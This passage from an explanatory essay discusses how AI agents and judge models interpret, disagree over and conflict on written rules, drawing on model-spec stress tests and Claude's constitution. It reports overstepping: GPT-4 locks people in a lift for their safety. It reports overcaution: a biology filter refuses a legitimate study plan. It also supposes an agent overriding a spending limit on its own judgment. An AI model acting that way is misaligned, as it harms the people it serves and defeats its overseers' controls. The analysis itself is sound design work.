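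For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of them.

Some of this disagreement may be due to error rather than ambiguity. If each of the five judges gave the wrong answer at random 13% of the time on a perfectly clear rule, they would fail to agree unanimously in half of the conversations. A disagreement rate above 85% is harder to explain by random error. It is close to the 94% expected if every judge answered by coin toss, although a single model that consistently read the rule differently could also cause it.

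The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and told all five judges to interpret them by the same method, such as reading a rule narrowly or by its purpose. Judgements were generally least consistent without such an instruction, but which instruction helped depended on the rule. Without one, the models tended to read rules broadly. On a broad reading, an agent that hears a hint about another ballot has "seen" it, so a designer who wants a narrower meaning has to specify it.

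In a second experiment, a small Qwen model reworded five other rules to reduce disagreement. A larger Qwen model then used twelve methods of interpretation adapted from American law to judge 5,000 conversations. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy. If the model finds that a reply complies under a share p of the twelve methods, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 0 when all twelve methods give the same verdict, 0.41 when one differs from the rest, and 1 when they split evenly. The table shows the average entropy for three of the rules, with their wording shortened.

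| Original rule | Entropy | Reworded rule | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.033 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | Do not infringe these rights | 0.096 |
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |

The last two rewordings replace a duty to act with a prohibition. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, but it does not promote torture either, so the new version is much easier to apply. Most of the seven human reviewers saw no substantial change in meaning, yet the new rule requires less. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistent judgements may still differ from what the rule's author intended. Removing the word "fair" from the voters' prompt would also reduce disagreement, but then the agents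 could approve an overpriced purchase.

In both experiments, models judged finished replies. An agent acting under a rule must also notice that the rule applies, so agreement among judges does not guarantee that agents will comply.

### Rules that conflict

Even clear rules can conflict. Suppose the agents' prompt also includes "If a server fails, replace it at once." When a server fails, an agent can either buy a replacement immediately and break the budget rule, or wait ten minutes for a vote and break the replacement rule.

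Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for conflicts of this kind on a large scale in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. A model specification sets out how a developer wants its models to behave, and the developer uses it in training. The researchers had models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model then scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, on a scale from 0 to 6.

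The answers diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases. That number is weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers designed every request to force a trade-off. Differences between companies also do not prove that any one document is faulty, since each company trains its models differently.

A comparison within one company is more informative. Three models judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's published specification, with the majority deciding each verdict. Each row of the table covers 1,000 requests, and an answer fails if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

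| Requests | All five models comply | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Strong disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 3.6% |
| Strong disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues reason that if the specification were consistent, five very different answers should usually include an acceptable one, so when all five fail, the specification may contradict itself. They found, for example, that the instruction to assume good intentions can conflict with safety restrictions when a request has both a harmful and a legitimate use. But even in the last row, at least one model complied about 95% of the time, so contradictions that no answer could resolve explain only a small part of the disagreement.

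Vague wording seems to matter more. Any two of the three judges agreed only 68% to 77% of the time, and overall agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent asked for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 found the curriculum acceptable because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet considered the omissions a violation of factual accuracy.

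These models learned their behaviour in training, so the results don't directly measure how agents handle two conflicting rules in a prompt. They do suggest a simple test, in which a designer gives several models the same difficult cases and rereads the rules wherever the answers differ. Ranking the rules by priority can settle some of the conflicts this reveals, for example by requiring a vote even when a server has failed.

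### Judgement and guarantees

One argument for prose is that rules might fail to anticipate some situations. Anthropic raises this concern in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes how the company wants its general-access Claude models to behave. It compares Claude to experienced professionals, whom people trust to use judgement instead of a rigid checklist. The constitution still contains some firm rules, which Anthropic calls hard constraints, such as never providing meaningful assistance with bioweapons attacks (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic tries to explain its reasons so that Claude can understand and ideally agree with them.

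The budget rule could include a reason too: "Vote separately, so that one agent's mistake does not influence the others." A voter that understands this might ignore a hint about the other ballots, even if the rule did not say that getting a hint counts as seeing them. But giving a reason does not always improve compliance. When Tsuchida and colleagues added one to their rule about marker comments, Claude Sonnet 5 followed the rule less often.

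A written document also lets people outside the company examine and criticise the rules. Yuval Shany of Oxford argues that Claude's constitution contributes to transparency and accountability, even though many parts are broad principles rather than clear rules. He adds, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that this transparency could have been more meaningful. The document's readability is limited because Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility. Anthropic also acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document, so readers need tests to judge whether Claude behaves as the text describes.

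Agents can badly misjudge how to apply a broad rule. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4 controlled an imaginary lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let humans come to harm. When a couple wanted to go to the lobby during a deadly epidemic, the model decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety. The researchers point out that legislators also leave some laws vague so that they can adapt to new circumstances, but courts then review how officials apply those laws, following earlier rulings. Agents have no such institutions unless somebody builds them. For the budget, a designer could store past decisions on split purchases and show them to later voters.

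Formal rules offer guarantees that anyone with the right skills can check. The proof of the $1,000 limit holds for every model and every prompt, even if the model misreads its instructions or tries to overspend. A constitution can't provide this guarantee, however thoroughly it explains its rules, because a hard constraint written in prose depends on the model following it unless another system also blocks the forbidden action. Claude 4 Opus, for example, had an additional filter for biological risks. Zhang and colleagues attribute some unnecessary refusals to that filter, including the refusal of a request for a synthetic biology study plan.

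Enforcing the budget rule exactly could also do harm. Suppose the failed server runs three of the four voters. At most one vote can arrive, so after ten minutes the harness blocks the purchase of the replacement that would bring the voters back. An agent that understood the purpose of the rule might buy the server anyway, but if it can make exceptions for itself, the spending limit no longer holds.

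The designer could instead set up a separate emergency fund of $50 a week that any agent could draw on without a vote. The prompt would describe what counts as an emergency. If the voters stopped running, an agent could rent a temporary server to restart them. Code would enforce the weekly cap, which would limit the waste if an agent misjudged an emergency.
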